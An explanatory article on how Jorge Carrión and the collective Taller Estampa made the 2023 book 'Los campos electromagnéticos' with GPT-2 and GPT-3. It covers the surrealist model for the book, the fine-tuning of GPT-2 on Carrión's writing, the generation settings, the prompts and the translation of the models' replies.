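# How Jorge Carrión and Taller Estampa wrote a book with GPT-2 and GPT-3

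## What did Carrión and Estampa set out to make, and with which models?

*Los campos electromagnéticos: teorías y prácticas de la escritura artificial* ("The Electromagnetic Fields: Theories and Practices of Artificial Writing") is a 152-page Spanish-language book that the Buenos Aires publisher Caja Negra released in 2023. It contains two essays by the Spanish writer Jorge Carrión and, between them, two texts that he and the Barcelona collective Taller Estampa generated with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Both are language models from the American company OpenAI, which means they are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Bookish's *Los campos electromagnéticos*, a bookseller's page, gives the byline as "Carrión, Jorge / Taller Estampa / GPT-2 y 3", which lists the two programs among the authors. The title refers to *Les Champs magnétiques* ("The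 Magnetic Fields"), a 1920 book by the French poets André Breton and Philippe Soupault and a founding work of surrealism.

The idea came from Estampa. According to Rodrigo (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial*, the collective invited Carrión to see its neural network projects. Grande Rosales (2025), in a review of the book titled *Los campos electromagnéticos*, dates the project to around 2021, before OpenAI's systems were open to everyone. She adds that Carrión accepted before he came across Julio Monteverde's Spanish translation of Breton and Soupault, published in 2020 for the centenary. The surrealist frame was thus added to a project that had begun as a look at how the models work.

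### The writer and the collective

Carrión (Tarragona, 1976) has a doctorate in humanities, as Azkuna Zentroa's *Jorge Carrión. Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) notes, and directs a master's programme in creative writing in Barcelona. His essays include *Librerías* (2013), on bookshops, and *Contra Amazon* (2019). In most of his earlier work on AI, he imagined how a machine would speak and wrote in that voice himself. La Voz's *Inteligencia artificial, ChatGPT y literatura* lists three such voices in three works, which Carrión also described to students in Geneva (Universidad de Ginebra, *Entrevista del 12 de diciembre de 2023 con Jorge Carrión*). The podcast *Solaris, ensayos sonoros* (2020–2021), which won an Ondas prize, has a voice named Ella ("She") that gradually turns into a gender-neutral plural. In the exhibition and book *Todos los museos son novelas de ciencia ficción* (2022), the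 algorithm is named Mare.

The novel *Membrana* (2021) goes furthest. Its narrators are a group of artificial intelligences who speak as *nosotras*, the feminine "we", and turn out to have exterminated humanity. Carrión said that he began with only the voice and the idea of a museum catalogue, and did not yet know what the narrators had done. He said he used the feminine because *inteligencia artificial* is a feminine noun in Spanish. Grande Rosales reads *Los campos electromagnéticos* as the utopian reverse of that novel. The books also differ in that language models generated the machine's lines in *Los campos electromagnéticos*, whereas Carrión wrote the narrators' lines in *Membrana* himself.

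Estampa's members are Roc Albalat, Pau Artigas, Marcel Pié, Marc Padró and Daniel Pitarch, according to CCCB Lab's *Estampa*. They are programmers, filmmakers and researchers. EINA's *Estampa* traces their interest in AI to the project *The Bad Pupil. Critical pedagogy for Artificial Intelligences* (2017–2018). Later pieces include *Auspices* (2019), an ironic work about prediction, *Martian Species* (2021), which used image-generating networks to imagine life on Mars, and *Host Images* (2022), on computer vision.

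Estampa set out their approach in *The Bad Pupil*, an essay published by CCCB Lab. For that project they ran an object-detection network over old paintings and a 1906 street film. They also replaced the labels of such networks with other vocabularies, including the absurd classification of animals that Jorge Luis Borges attributed to a Chinese encyclopaedia. The exercise showed that a network detects only the categories somebody has given it. Estampa also argued for working with small collections of data and modest computers, partly because large companies own the large ones. They distrusted the usual metaphors for AI. In their view, saying that an AI "has painted" a Rembrandt makes a statistical reproduction of his style sound like more than it is. Including GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the book's byline is slightly at odds with that view, and closer to Carrión's habit of calling such systems allies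 and companions.

### Automatic writing

Breton and Soupault, both in their early twenties, wrote *Les Champs magnétiques* in sessions spread over several weeks in the spring of 1919. They used automatic writing, working fast and without corrections to express the unconscious. The method grew out of a private obsession with phrases that came to Breton when he was half asleep, such as "There is a man cut in two by a window", which the preface to the Spanish translation describes, as excerpted in El Boomeran's *Los campos magnéticos* (2021). Soupault's first poem came from a similar phrase that he kept hearing while he recovered from an illness.

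The rules of automatic writing took their familiar form in Breton's first surrealist manifesto of 1924, five years after the practice began. Carrión (2023) quotes them at some length in *La escritura artificial*, a published extract from the book's introduction. The writer should enter the most passive or receptive state possible and forget about talent, his own and everyone else's. He should choose no subject beforehand and write so quickly that he can neither stop nor feel tempted to reread his words.

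Carrión's reason for reviving this book is chiefly historical. He argues that literature passed in the 1920s from conscious writing to writing that drew on the unconscious, and that it is going through a comparable change now as machine learning begins to produce prose and verse. He calls this a move from *escritura automática* (automatic writing) to *escritura automatizada* (automated writing). He also finds in surrealism a precedent for reducing the author's control, because the surrealist writer acted as a medium and the movement attacked the romantic idea of genius. He grants that the source of the words is different. The surrealists turned a part of their own psyche into literature, whereas the aim now is to invite "exobrains", his word for thinking machines outside the head, to join in telling stories.

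In Geneva he gave a further reason: algorithms "write in a very surrealist way". He attributed this to their immaturity, since they could not yet represent reality in a more lifelike way. If he is right, better models than those of that period would write less like surrealists.

The parallel holds only in part as a description of technique. A language model is fast, and in ordinary use it does not go back to revise, but it computes each new word from the preceding text, so in a sense it is always rereading. Breton wanted no subject, whereas the texts made with GPT-3 started from titles and questions that people had chosen. Carrión also edited the results. He draws what is probably a stronger link in a passage that Grande Rosales quotes, where he describes *Les Champs magnétiques* as a book whose conception, writing and editing are at least as interesting as its text.

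### The four parts

*Escrituras no-creativas de la IA* (Yagmour Figuera, 2023) gives the title and contents of each part of the book. Carrión wrote the introduction, "Teorías y prácticas de la escritura artificial" (pages 13 to 47), which moves from surrealism to the digitisation of culture and then to a short history of what he calls predictive literature.

Part 01 shares the book's title and consists of text from GPT-3. Some pieces resemble stories or poems, others resemble letters, testimony or essays, and some are exchanges of questions and answers. Many of the pieces' titles are technological versions of titles in Breton and Soupault.

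The title of Part 02, "Una escritura artificial de las prácticas y las teorías", reverses that of Carrión's introduction. The part is a sort of essay on artificial intelligence, generated with a version of GPT-2 that Estampa had trained to write like Carrión. It is signed Jorge Carrión Espejo, "Jorge Carrión Mirror". In the epilogue, on pages 123 to 133, Carrión writes in his own name again and explains how he and Estampa produced and edited the two machine texts.

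Estampa is named on the cover, but the book contains no essay by the group. Estampa invited Carrión, did the technical work and ran the experiments with him. Carrión said in Geneva that he supplied the questions and instructions, set the criteria and edited what the models wrote.

### What a language model does

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. After "the mirror of" it might give a high probability to "the", a lower one to "water" and almost none to "although". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole passage of tokens t₁ to tₙ is therefore a product:

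P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The calculation does not check whether a sentence is true. In CCCB's *The Infinite Talk*, Estampa later similarly described text-generating networks as systems of "statistical imitation" that look for probable ways to continue a set of examples.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and general stage, the model processes an enormous body of text, and a procedure adjusts the parameters each time to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. For GPT-3, much of this text came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that OpenAI, by Carrión's figures, filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen body of text, and the output comes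 to resemble it. A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer. It doesn't change the parameters, and it affects only that session.

### Two models, two kinds of access

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in several sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion, more than a hundred times as many. In another review, *Los campos electromagnéticos*, Cescut (2023) calls the improvement "abysmal", meaning immense, but notes that many errors remained, especially in complex texts.

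For making the book, access to the model mattered as much as its size. OpenAI let anyone download GPT-2, including its parameters, so people outside the company could run it on their own machines and train it further. Many people built on it. In *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code*, Hua and Raley (2023) study two popular applications, the text adventure *AI Dungeon* and the language art project *This Word Does Not Exist*. A workshop could also retrain GPT-2 on a single author. LAIA's *Silvina Ocampo*, for example, is a Spanish version that a group in Argentina fine-tuned on Ocampo's work.

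GPT-3 stayed on OpenAI's servers. Outsiders used it through an application programming interface (API), which let their programs send requests to the model and receive text back. Carrión found such interfaces so user-friendly that he called them child's play. But nobody outside the company could download the model and alter it, and any retraining would have had to go through OpenAI.

This largely explains why the book has two machine texts and two methods. Estampa could change GPT-2 itself, so they fine-tuned it on Carrión's writing. GPT-3 was more fluent but came ready-made, so the work went into the prompts, many modelled on the titles of the surrealist book. GPT-2 also suited the collective's taste. When explaining a text model they trained in 2024 on the archive of a Barcelona cultural centre, Estampa said that large models "mimic the average", whereas small ones trained on little data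 are more prone to unlikely combinations.

Carrión and Taller Estampa used GPT-2 and GPT-3, but much of the writing about the book mistakenly calls these models ChatGPT. Marcuzzi (2023), who interviewed Carrión for the news agency Télam when he launched the book in Buenos Aires that March, calls Jorge Carrión Espejo a "chatGPT-2". Rodrigo refers to ChatGPT "in its versions 2 and 3", and Grande Rosales adds "Chat" to both names. García Recoaro (2024), in *Los campos electromagnéticos*, quotes the answers of a "Chat GPT-3" and also dates the release of GPT-5 to 2023 instead of 2025. Carrión himself writes "ChatGPT3" in *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*.

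ChatGPT is a conversational service that OpenAI opened at the end of November 2022. It used a later model than GPT-2 and GPT-3, with additional training in dialogue. Confusing it with the book's models matters most for Part 02, because a reader who has ChatGPT in mind will picture an assistant trying to fulfil a request for an essay. The GPT-2 behind Jorge Carrión Espejo had no dialogue training and only continued text.

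### Was it the first such book in Spanish?

Caja Negra advertised the book as "the first collaboration in Spanish between people and machines" to produce a book. Cescut, García Recoaro and La Voz repeat the claim in their own words but don't mention checking for earlier examples, so their agreement adds little support.

Taken literally, the publisher's claim is wrong, because *Mexica: 20 años, 20 historias*, a printed collection of stories generated by a program, appeared in 2017. The program, by the Mexican researcher Rafael Pérez y Pérez, builds plots from explicit rules and doesn't use a neural network trained on a large body of text. If "machines" means language models like GPT, the closest competitor is by the artist Paola Torres Núñez del Prado. By 2020 she had retrained GPT-2 on poetry in Spanish and then fine-tuned it on South American examples, as she explains in *The Time of Man*.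 She fed the resulting poems to a speech synthesiser that imitated the voice of the Peruvian poet Jorge Eduardo Eielson, and issued them on four seven-inch vinyl records. *Los campos electromagnéticos* was therefore not the first literary use of GPT-2 in Spanish, though her poems came out on records rather than as a book. Scholars who have since written about *Los campos electromagnéticos* have named no earlier printed book in Spanish made with a GPT model, so the publisher's claim may well be right in that narrower form.

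## How was GPT-2 trained to write like Carrión?

For Part 02, Carrión wanted "to create a program that wrote like me". He describes the training in one sentence of the epilogue, which Saum-Pascual (2026) quotes in *Lost in the Fields*, an article about the book and her own attempts to write with GPT-4. Estampa trained GPT-2 on three sets of texts. One was a large number of texts published in Spanish, which enabled the model to write in Spanish. Another came from Carrión's reading: literary classics, general books on contemporary technology and culture, and books that had mattered in his literary, cultural and sentimental education. The third consisted of his own articles, essays and novels.

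The general collection was necessary because no single writer produces enough text to teach a model a language. OpenAI trained the original GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text. A typical novel takes up less than one megabyte, so even thirty books by Carrión would be less than a thousandth of that.

The abstract of Saum-Pascual's article nevertheless describes a model "trained exclusively on his oeuvre". Carrión's sentence contradicts this, and so does the body of her article. Grande Rosales is more accurate when she describes the training "dataset" as Carrión's articles and part of his library, from great classics to books by friends and recent works on culture, though she leaves out the general Spanish texts. The difference affects how to read Part 02, because a phrase may come from a book in Carrión's library whether or not it sounds like him.

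### The order of the training

Pretraining and fine-tuning both adjust the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a paper on a model of about GPT-2's size, give the standard formula, which for a single text is:

L = −[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words the author wrote. A model trained on general Spanish and then on Carrión's essays keeps most of its grammar but becomes more likely to produce his vocabulary and turns of phrase.

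LAIA's Silvina Ocampo model shows how small such a job can be. The group started from an existing Spanish GPT-2 and trained it on the full set of Ocampo texts four times. Each run took 58 steps of eight passages, or about 460 passages. The average loss per token on the texts used for checking fell from 2.47 after the first run to 2.28 after the fourth. This is equivalent to going from a choice among about twelve equally likely tokens to a choice among about ten.

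Reports differ on what text Estampa used in the final stage of training Carrión's model, which Carrión calls refinement. Marcuzzi writes that it consisted of his earlier books, while La Voz reports that it also included many other books from his library. La Voz's account is probably less reliable, because it treats the refinement and Carrión's editing of the finished texts as one step. Training the model last on Carrión's prose alone would have given his writing a strong influence on its style. If the other books were included, the style would have depended on how much text each author contributed.

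Carrión told Marcuzzi that the texts used to refine the model matter more than those used to train its base. This is plausible for style but much less so for grammar and general vocabulary, since the model must have learned most of its Spanish from the larger base collection.

### What Carrión and Estampa did not disclose

The published accounts don't give the model's size, the amount of text in any of the three bodies, or the number of training passes over them. Saum-Pascual gives the parameter count of the largest GPT-2, but nothing shows that Estampa used that version rather than one of the three smaller ones.

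It is also unclear whether Estampa started from a model that had already been trained. "GPT-2" can mean a neural network design or the parameters that OpenAI obtained by training that design on web pages. Estampa may have started from OpenAI's parameters and continued the training in Spanish, or they may have used only the design and started from random parameters. Saum-Pascual raises both possibilities and notes that the epilogue doesn't settle the matter. She doesn't consider that Estampa, like the LAIA group, could have started from a GPT-2 that somebody else had already trained in Spanish.

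In 2020–2021, Colquhoun and Couso Díaz, two graduate fellows at Vanderbilt University, found it hard to work from OpenAI's parameters. *GPT-2 no habla español* reports that when they gave the original model a prompt in Spanish, it produced almost unreadable text with faulty grammar and spelling. The output included "esc rib idos", a wrong participle of the verb *escribir* (to write) broken into three. GPT-2's vocabulary of tokens, which OpenAI derived from mostly English text, probably caused such fragments. It has single tokens for common English words but splits many Spanish words into short pieces that the model has to reassemble.

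They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on Cervantes's *Novelas ejemplares* and both volumes of *Don Quixote*. They report in *GPT No Habla Español* that the new model used Spanish vocabulary, inserted the names of Cervantes's characters and imitated his heavy use of dialogue. Most grammatical elements were in the right places, but the text made no sense. The pair and two colleagues had earlier fine-tuned GPT-2 on James M. Cain's crime novels and the screenplay of *Double Indemnity*. That model reproduced the tone and the screenplay format, but its plots were incoherent. The comparison isn't controlled, since Cervantes's seventeenth-century Spanish is also further from the language of the web than Cain's English. Still, it suggests that fine-tuning an English-trained GPT-2 on a few books by one author could make its output look like Spanish without giving it much command of the language.

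Colquhoun and Couso Díaz also collected other people's solutions. An Italian group had trained a model with GPT-2's design on about 13 gigabytes of Italian text. Wietse de Vries and Malvina Nissim had adapted the English model to Italian and Dutch by retraining the layer that represents its vocabulary. For Spanish, Oñate Latorre and Ortiz Fuentes, in *gpt2 spanish*, made a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens, because the English one handled Spanish word forms and grammar poorly. Carrión's "large number of texts published in Spanish" would fit any of these approaches. It only makes it unlikely that OpenAI's English model was fine-tuned directly on his books.

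### A later project by Estampa

Estampa have described their training procedure in more detail for *The Infinite Talk*, an installation that generated an imaginary lecture for eleven hours a day at the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, in February and March 2024. In CCCB's *Reflex Actions. Generative AI Tools and the Archive*, Estampa explain that the network was first trained on a broad collection of text, "a kind of language learning". They then trained it again on only transcripts of talks from the centre's archive, which holds some 2,300 video and audio recordings, according to CCCB. They did this on a powerful consumer computer, without using a company's online service.

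Estampa probably took a network that others had already trained in the language and specialised it, because they call the generic training "predetermined" and write "we did" only about the second training. They also call the second stage "refinement", the word Carrión uses for the last stage of his model.

If Estampa worked on the book the same way they worked on *The Infinite Talk* a few years later, Jorge Carrión Espejo began as a ready-made Spanish model, and Carrión's "large number of texts" refers mostly to texts that someone else had used to pretrain it. This evidence is only indirect, because *The Infinite Talk* came after the book, Estampa do not name the network behind it, and its archive of lectures was a different kind of material from one writer's library.

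### The generation settings

Carrión and Estampa were more open about how they ran the finished model. Under the name Jorge Carrión Espejo, they printed six generation settings, which control how a program picks the next token from the model's probabilities: temperature 1.0, repetition penalty 2.0, top_p 1.0, top_k 50, sampling on and 2 beams.

These names match the parameters of Transformers, a free software library from the company Hugging Face, so Estampa probably used it. Hugging Face's *Generation* documents the library's single "generate" method for producing text, and the company's *Text generation strategies* includes GPT-2 in a list of models.

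The model first gives each token a score, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. Keskar and colleagues write the conversion as follows, where xᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T)

Suppose a text has reached the words *la memoria* ("memory") and only four tokens can follow. Their scores, invented for illustration, are 4 for *de* ("of"), 3 for *del* ("of the"), 2 for *y* ("and") and −1 for *azul* ("blue"). At temperature 1.0 their probabilities are about 66, 24, 9 and 0.4 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 would raise *de* to 87 per cent, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 49. Saum-Pascual describes 1.0 as a moderate level of randomness. More exactly, a temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

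Top_k and top_p both remove unlikely tokens before the program chooses the next one. With top_k at 50, it considers only the fifty most probable tokens in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Top_p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 0.9. At 1.0 that group is the whole vocabulary, so the setting has no effect.

With sampling on, the program draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so *y* would follow *la memoria* about one time in eleven. With sampling off, it would always take the most probable token. With two beams, the program develops two versions of the passage at once and returns the one that is more probable as a whole. This somewhat reduces the randomness that sampling introduces, because it favours the more predictable version.

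Saum-Pascual describes the six settings together as "a deliberate calibration" of Carrión's mirror, which is probably too strong for three of them. Temperature 1.0, top_k 50 and top_p 1.0 are the library's usual starting values. They are also the defaults listed in *lm_polygraph.utils.generation_parameters module*, a reference page for LM-Polygraph, a toolkit that runs Hugging Face models. By default, sampling is off, there is one beam, and the repetition penalty is 1.0, which means no penalty. Estampa's visible choices were therefore to turn on sampling, add a beam and set the penalty to 2.0.

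### A strong penalty on repetition

Keskar and colleagues introduced this penalty to reduce repetition while avoiding errors that sampling can cause. A program that always takes the most probable token tends to repeat phrases and sentences. Sampling reduces the repetition, but it sometimes passes over a correct answer that the model ranked first. In their example, the model gives Canberra the highest probability as the capital of Australia, but Melbourne and Sydney also have some probability, so sampling can pick one of them instead. They proposed dividing the score of every token already used by a number θ, then almost always choosing the token with the highest score. They found that a θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance, and noted that the method works only if the model has learned reliable enough probabilities.

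The table shows the penalty applied to the example, assuming that *de* is the only one of the four tokens that has already appeared in the passage.

| Next token | Score | No penalty | Penalty 1.2 | Penalty 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *de* | 4 | 66% | 50% | 21% |
| *del* | 3 | 24% | 36% | 57% |
| *y* | 2 | 9% | 13% | 21% |
| *azul* | −1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |

*De* remains the most likely next word with the value that Keskar and colleagues recommend. Estampa's value lowers the score of *de* from 4 to 2, which makes *del* more than twice as likely. After *del*, the next noun has to be masculine and singular, so penalising one word can change the rest of the sentence.

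The formula as printed in *CTRL* would make a repeated token more probable when its score is negative, because dividing a negative score by 2 brings it closer to zero. Hugging Face's library avoids this by multiplying negative scores instead, so −1 becomes −2.

The penalty applies to prepositions as well as to more distinctive words, and it is the same whether a token has appeared once or fifty times. Spanish prose uses *de*, *la*, *que* and the comma so often that all of them will have been penalized after a few sentences. This probably pushes the program toward rarer words and less usual constructions as a passage grows longer, which may produce odd syntax. This is an inference from the arithmetic. Carrión edited the text before publication, and nobody has published the raw output or a version with a lower penalty for comparison.

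The two beams complicate the inference. When the library works with beams, it converts the scores into log probabilities before applying the penalty, so a penalty of 2 amounts to squaring a used token's probability. In the example, *de* would fall only from 66 to about 56 per cent and stay in first place. If *y* were the repeated token, it would fall from 9 per cent to less than 1. The penalty therefore has little effect on a word that the grammar almost requires, but nearly eliminates a repeated word that was one option among several. If Estampa did use this library, the setting probably disrupted the choice of words and the coherence of the argument more than the grammar. That would agree with Carrión's judgement that the syntax was correct but the coherence was missing, though a small model could have the same weakness without any penalty.

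Estampa's repetition penalty of 2.0 is high compared with other work. *SweCTRL-Mini* (2023), a study of a Swedish model based on CTRL, tested penalties from 1 to 2 in its search for good settings. Without a penalty, that model often repeated phrases of up to five tokens, which shows why users of small models wanted one. According to *LZ Penalty* (2025), recent chat models largely do without a repetition penalty because better training has reduced repetition.

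### Where did "Visions" come from?

On page 129 of the book, Carrión puzzles over a sentence that Jorge Carrión Espejo generated. In it, people begin to perceive artificial intelligences as intelligent beings, and "us" receives the name "Visions". The speaking "we" could echo *Membrana*, if that novel was among the training texts. Carrión could not trace the English name to any of his books, and he left the question open.

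Saum-Pascual briefly considers whether the word was in one of the general works on technology. She then argues that if it wasn't in any of the texts Estampa used for retraining, the model must have retained it from OpenAI's original training, which "feels like the only technical possibility". She concludes that retraining never fully removes a model's original data, and that anyone who writes with such a model also takes on the model's past.

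Fine-tuning leaves much of a model's earlier training in place, and "Visions" must have occurred many times in the English web pages OpenAI used to train GPT-2. But Carrión ruled out only his own books, which were one of the three bodies of text. The word could easily have been in either of the other two, since Spanish books about technology and contemporary culture are full of English titles, brand names and quotations, and a large general collection of Spanish texts would contain more.

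The model could also have produced "Visions" even if the word never appeared in its training text, because it builds words from parts. The Spanish plural *visiones* has no accent and differs from the English word by one letter. If the tokenizer divided *Visiones* into "Vision" and "es", the model only had to pick "s" instead of "es" to produce "Visions". Because the program sampled from fifty candidates at each step, occasional slips of this kind are likely.

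Saum-Pascual's explanation also requires that Estampa started from OpenAI's parameters. If their starting model had learned only from Spanish texts, the word could not have come from English pretraining. Estampa could narrow the question by disclosing which model they started from and searching the training texts for the word.

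## How were the GPT-3 texts prompted and translated?

For Part 01, Carrión and Estampa used Davinci, the largest of the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users. They used the model as supplied, so they had to steer it mainly through prompts.

### Which version of Davinci?

OpenAI offered several models under the Davinci name, and they responded to prompts differently. The first, from 2020, only continued text. Given a question, it might answer, but it might also add a second question, because lists of questions are common on the web. Users learned to write prompts that an answer was likely to follow, such as the start of an interview. OpenAI trained later versions on instructions paired with answers that people had written or approved. These versions usually responded to a bare question or title as the user intended. OpenAI let users test an early one in 2021 and made its successors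 the default in January 2022.

No published account of the book gives the version of GPT-3 or its generation settings. Grande Rosales mentions a brief technical note at the start of Part 01 but doesn't quote it, so the book itself may give the version. She dates the project to around 2021, which is consistent with either kind of GPT-3 model.

The version of GPT-3 affects how much of the prompting a reader can see. If Carrión and Estampa used the first Davinci, they may have surrounded each question with text that the book doesn't print, which would have helped set the tone of the replies. With a later version, the question alone would have been enough, and some of the agreeable tone would have come from OpenAI's training. In his introduction, Carrión describes GPT-2 and GPT-3 as producing text from "simple instructions". This fits a later version slightly better, but people described the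 first GPT-3 in the same way.

### Surrealist titles for a digital world

Carrión explains on page 124 that many of the prompts were adapted titles from *Les Champs magnétiques*. The first title in the surrealist book, "El espejo sin azogue" in Spanish ("The Mirror without Silvering"), became "El espejo de píxeles" ("The Pixel Mirror"). The last title, about masks and coloured heat, became "Las máscaras de los avatares" ("The Masks of the Avatars"). Grande Rosales lists other additions, including hackers, television series, surveillance, Google Earth, quantum computing and Twitter. According to La Voz, Carrión prepared his list of instructions before the writing session.

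Carrión described the result to Marcuzzi as a free remake. He compared it with two remakes of Borges, Pablo Katchadjian's *El Aleph engordado* ("The Fattened Aleph") and Agustín Fernández Mallo's *El hacedor (de Borges), Remake*. Katchadjian kept Borges's story and added sentences of his own. Carrión and Estampa kept much less of their original because, by Carrión's account, they gave Davinci an altered title without the accompanying poem. Any trace of Breton and Soupault's prose would have to have come from the model's pretraining.

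The pixel-mirror text, which Yagmour Figuera quotes from page 52, is not very surrealist. It first says that people have a fairly clear idea of what they see in a mirror, but may see things that aren't there or miss things that are. It then calls the pixel mirror a useful tool for finding out what you really look like, with every detail clear and no distortion or interpretation.

Yagmour Figuera finds a paradox in the passage and asks whether AI could reflect humanity more accurately than people's own accounts of human nature. A simpler explanation is that Davinci continued "pixel mirror" as if it were a product name, in the style of the product descriptions that are very common on the web. The passage reads more like advertising than automatic writing, which counts against Carrión's view that algorithms of the period wrote in a very surrealist way.

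### Questions and answers

Carrión also asked the model direct questions, and García Recoaro quotes several of the exchanges. When Carrión asked whether AI likes to write, the model answered "Yes, thank you for asking" and added that writing helped it to understand itself. When he asked the title question of Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, it answered that "we androids" dream of them all the time and that they are sweet and soft. In another exchange, it answered that a person could fall in love with a machine. The Uruguayan newspaper La Mañana quotes a more cautious answer, that the Terminator probably could not exist but killer robots might.

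*Les Champs magnétiques* also has a chapter in dialogue. Breton wanted surrealist dialogue to free both speakers from the duty to be polite, so a reply that starts by thanking the questioner falls short of his ideal.

Some questions asked for a link between two subjects, such as Prometheus and Frankenstein. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* *The Modern Prometheus*, so the web pages in Davinci's pretraining must have connected the two many times, although Grande Rosales describes them as having no apparent relation.

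Creativity came up repeatedly, and the replies about it that Yagmour Figuera quotes conflict. According to the reply on page 62, human creativity rests on inductive thinking and artificial creativity on deductive thinking. This is nearly the reverse of how language models work, since they generalise from examples, as induction does. According to the reply on page 78, humans generate new ideas and artificial creativity imitates the human process. But when Carrión asked the model whether it was creative, the reply, on page 63, was that it was very creative and enjoyed contributing new ideas.

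Most of Part 01 is in the first person, and Yagmour Figuera points out that the speaker is usually human. One text refers to people's fear that AI will end up dominating "us", and another calls AI a blind god and "us" its blind worshippers (pages 55 and 56). When Carrión asked how the model had started to write, the reply was "At school, in language class, like everyone" (page 72).

The pretraining text is enough to explain such replies. People wrote nearly all of it, and people explaining how they learned to write usually mention school. Yagmour Figuera instead attributes the replies to a design that tries to hide the system's artificial character. But the voice changed with the question, and the reply to Dick's title, which mentions androids, was in an android's voice.

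### The first book written by an AI

Carrión repeatedly asked which book was the first written by an AI. Yagmour Figuera collected four replies and compared them with the facts.

| Page | Reply | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | *El código del diablo* ("The Devil's Code"), by the cyberpunk novelist Carolyn Meinel | Meinel writes about hacking and isn't a novelist |
| 59 | *The Little Prince*, by Antoine de Saint-Exupéry | Saint-Exupéry wrote it himself, and it appeared in 1943 |
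| 85 | *The Life 3.0 Code*, published in 2019 | The nearest real title is *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark |
| 93 | Not known for certain, but probably from 2025 | This is two years after *Los campos electromagnéticos* came out |

A correct reply depends on what counts as a book by an AI. Grande Rosales names *1 the Road* (2018), which Ross Goodwin produced with a neural network on a road trip. An earlier candidate is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984), published under the name of a program called Racter.

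The replies differ because the program draws tokens at random from the model's probabilities. If Davinci had given one title a probability of 90 per cent, all four attempts would have produced it about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If ten titles had been equally likely, the four attempts would have produced four different titles about half the time (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 / 10⁴ ≈ 0.50). The variety in the book therefore suggests that no single title was highly probable. This evidence is limited, because Carrión chose what to print and may have left out repeated answers.

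Each token also affects the ones that follow. Once a reply contains "the cyberpunk novelist", the likely continuation is a name, and the program doesn't check whether that person writes novels. The reply on page 93 starts with "It is not known for certain", a common opening for statements about distant origins. An estimated date usually follows, and Davinci generated one in the future, although the verb was in the past tense.

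A temperature close to zero would have made the replies agree with each other, but they could still have been false. False statements that a language model presents as fact are called hallucinations. In his Universidad de Ginebra interview, Carrión warned that ChatGPT also has no check on whether its text is true.

### Replies in English

Some replies to the prompts came back in English. Carrión called this a "colonial logic" and put those replies through Google Translate (page 128).

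The main cause was probably that the pretraining text was mostly English. By OpenAI's count, about 93 per cent of the words were English and less than 1 per cent were Spanish. A long prompt in Spanish still makes a Spanish continuation very likely, while a short title indicates the language less clearly, especially if it contains a term such as "hackers", "big data" or "Google Earth", all of which are on Grande Rosales's list.

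"Colonial" is a strong word for a statistical imbalance, but the imbalance came from OpenAI's choices as well as from the web. The company filtered Common Crawl by keeping pages that resembled certain reference collections, which were mostly in English.

English words also remain in the printed Spanish. The pixel-mirror text includes "Solo el mirror" ("Only the mirror"). In the reply on page 63, the speaker enjoys thinking "out of the box" and considers creativity one of its main "assets". Google Translate easily handles a word as common as "mirror", so a failed translation probably isn't the cause. Davinci may have mixed the two languages, or someone may have left the word in English on purpose. "Assets" could also have come from Spanish business writing, which borrows many such terms.

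### What can a reader still attribute to GPT-3?

The published accounts don't identify which passages Davinci generated in English. Cescut adds that the book doesn't mark human changes to the machine-generated texts. A sentence in Part 01 could be Spanish that Davinci generated or Google's translation of its English, and Carrión may have revised either.

García Recoaro quotes a short poem that Davinci very probably generated in English as two rhyming pairs, which lost their rhyme in translation. Carrión had asked whether AI could write "authentic" poetry, and the reply was yes, followed by four lines that don't rhyme in Spanish. Translated back into English, the first two lines end in "night" and "bright", and the last two in "life" and "alive". The Spanish for "burns bright", *arde brillante*, is also an odd phrase that follows the English word for word.

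Grammatical gender also supports this. The poem's speaker is masculine, but the reply about creativity uses the feminine *creativa*. The English lines would not have shown a gender, so it had to be added in translation.

But Davinci probably generated the reply about electric sheep in Spanish. It begins *Soñamos los androides*, with the verb before the subject, as in the Spanish question. A translation from English would more likely have started with *Los androides*.

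A reader of a translated passage can still attribute the statements and their order to GPT-3, unless Carrión changed them. The choice of *The Little Prince*, for instance, would survive translation. The reader can be much less sure that the rhythm, gender and individual words came from GPT-3. Even in the original English, some of the phrasing was far from new. Carrión's introduction describes these models as writing without plagiarising a single phrase from the internet, but that can't be literally true of stock phrases such as wind that howls in the night.

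In *Scenarios of the Imminent Future*, Carrión wrote that machine translation had yet to challenge more demanding literature, in prose or verse. He thought it suitable for manuals, self-help books and other plain texts, and expected their translators to end up checking automatic versions. According to Cescut, he also reports in the book that publishers were already offering translators a separate contract for this checking. Yet in Part 01 Carrión used Google Translate on literary texts, apparently including verse, and checked the translations himself.

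### Training and prompting compared

García Recoaro describes the two methods as feeding GPT-2 and talking with GPT-3. *Cartografía de la inteligencia artificial generativa* (Albalat, Artigas and colleagues, 2024), an essay by the five members of Estampa, connects this difference with a wider change in AI. People used to train AI tools for a specific kind of output, such as faces or text in a particular style. Newer tools can respond to all kinds of instructions because their training data are much larger and more varied. The essay adds that this increase in scale has made people more dependent on the systems around the tools.

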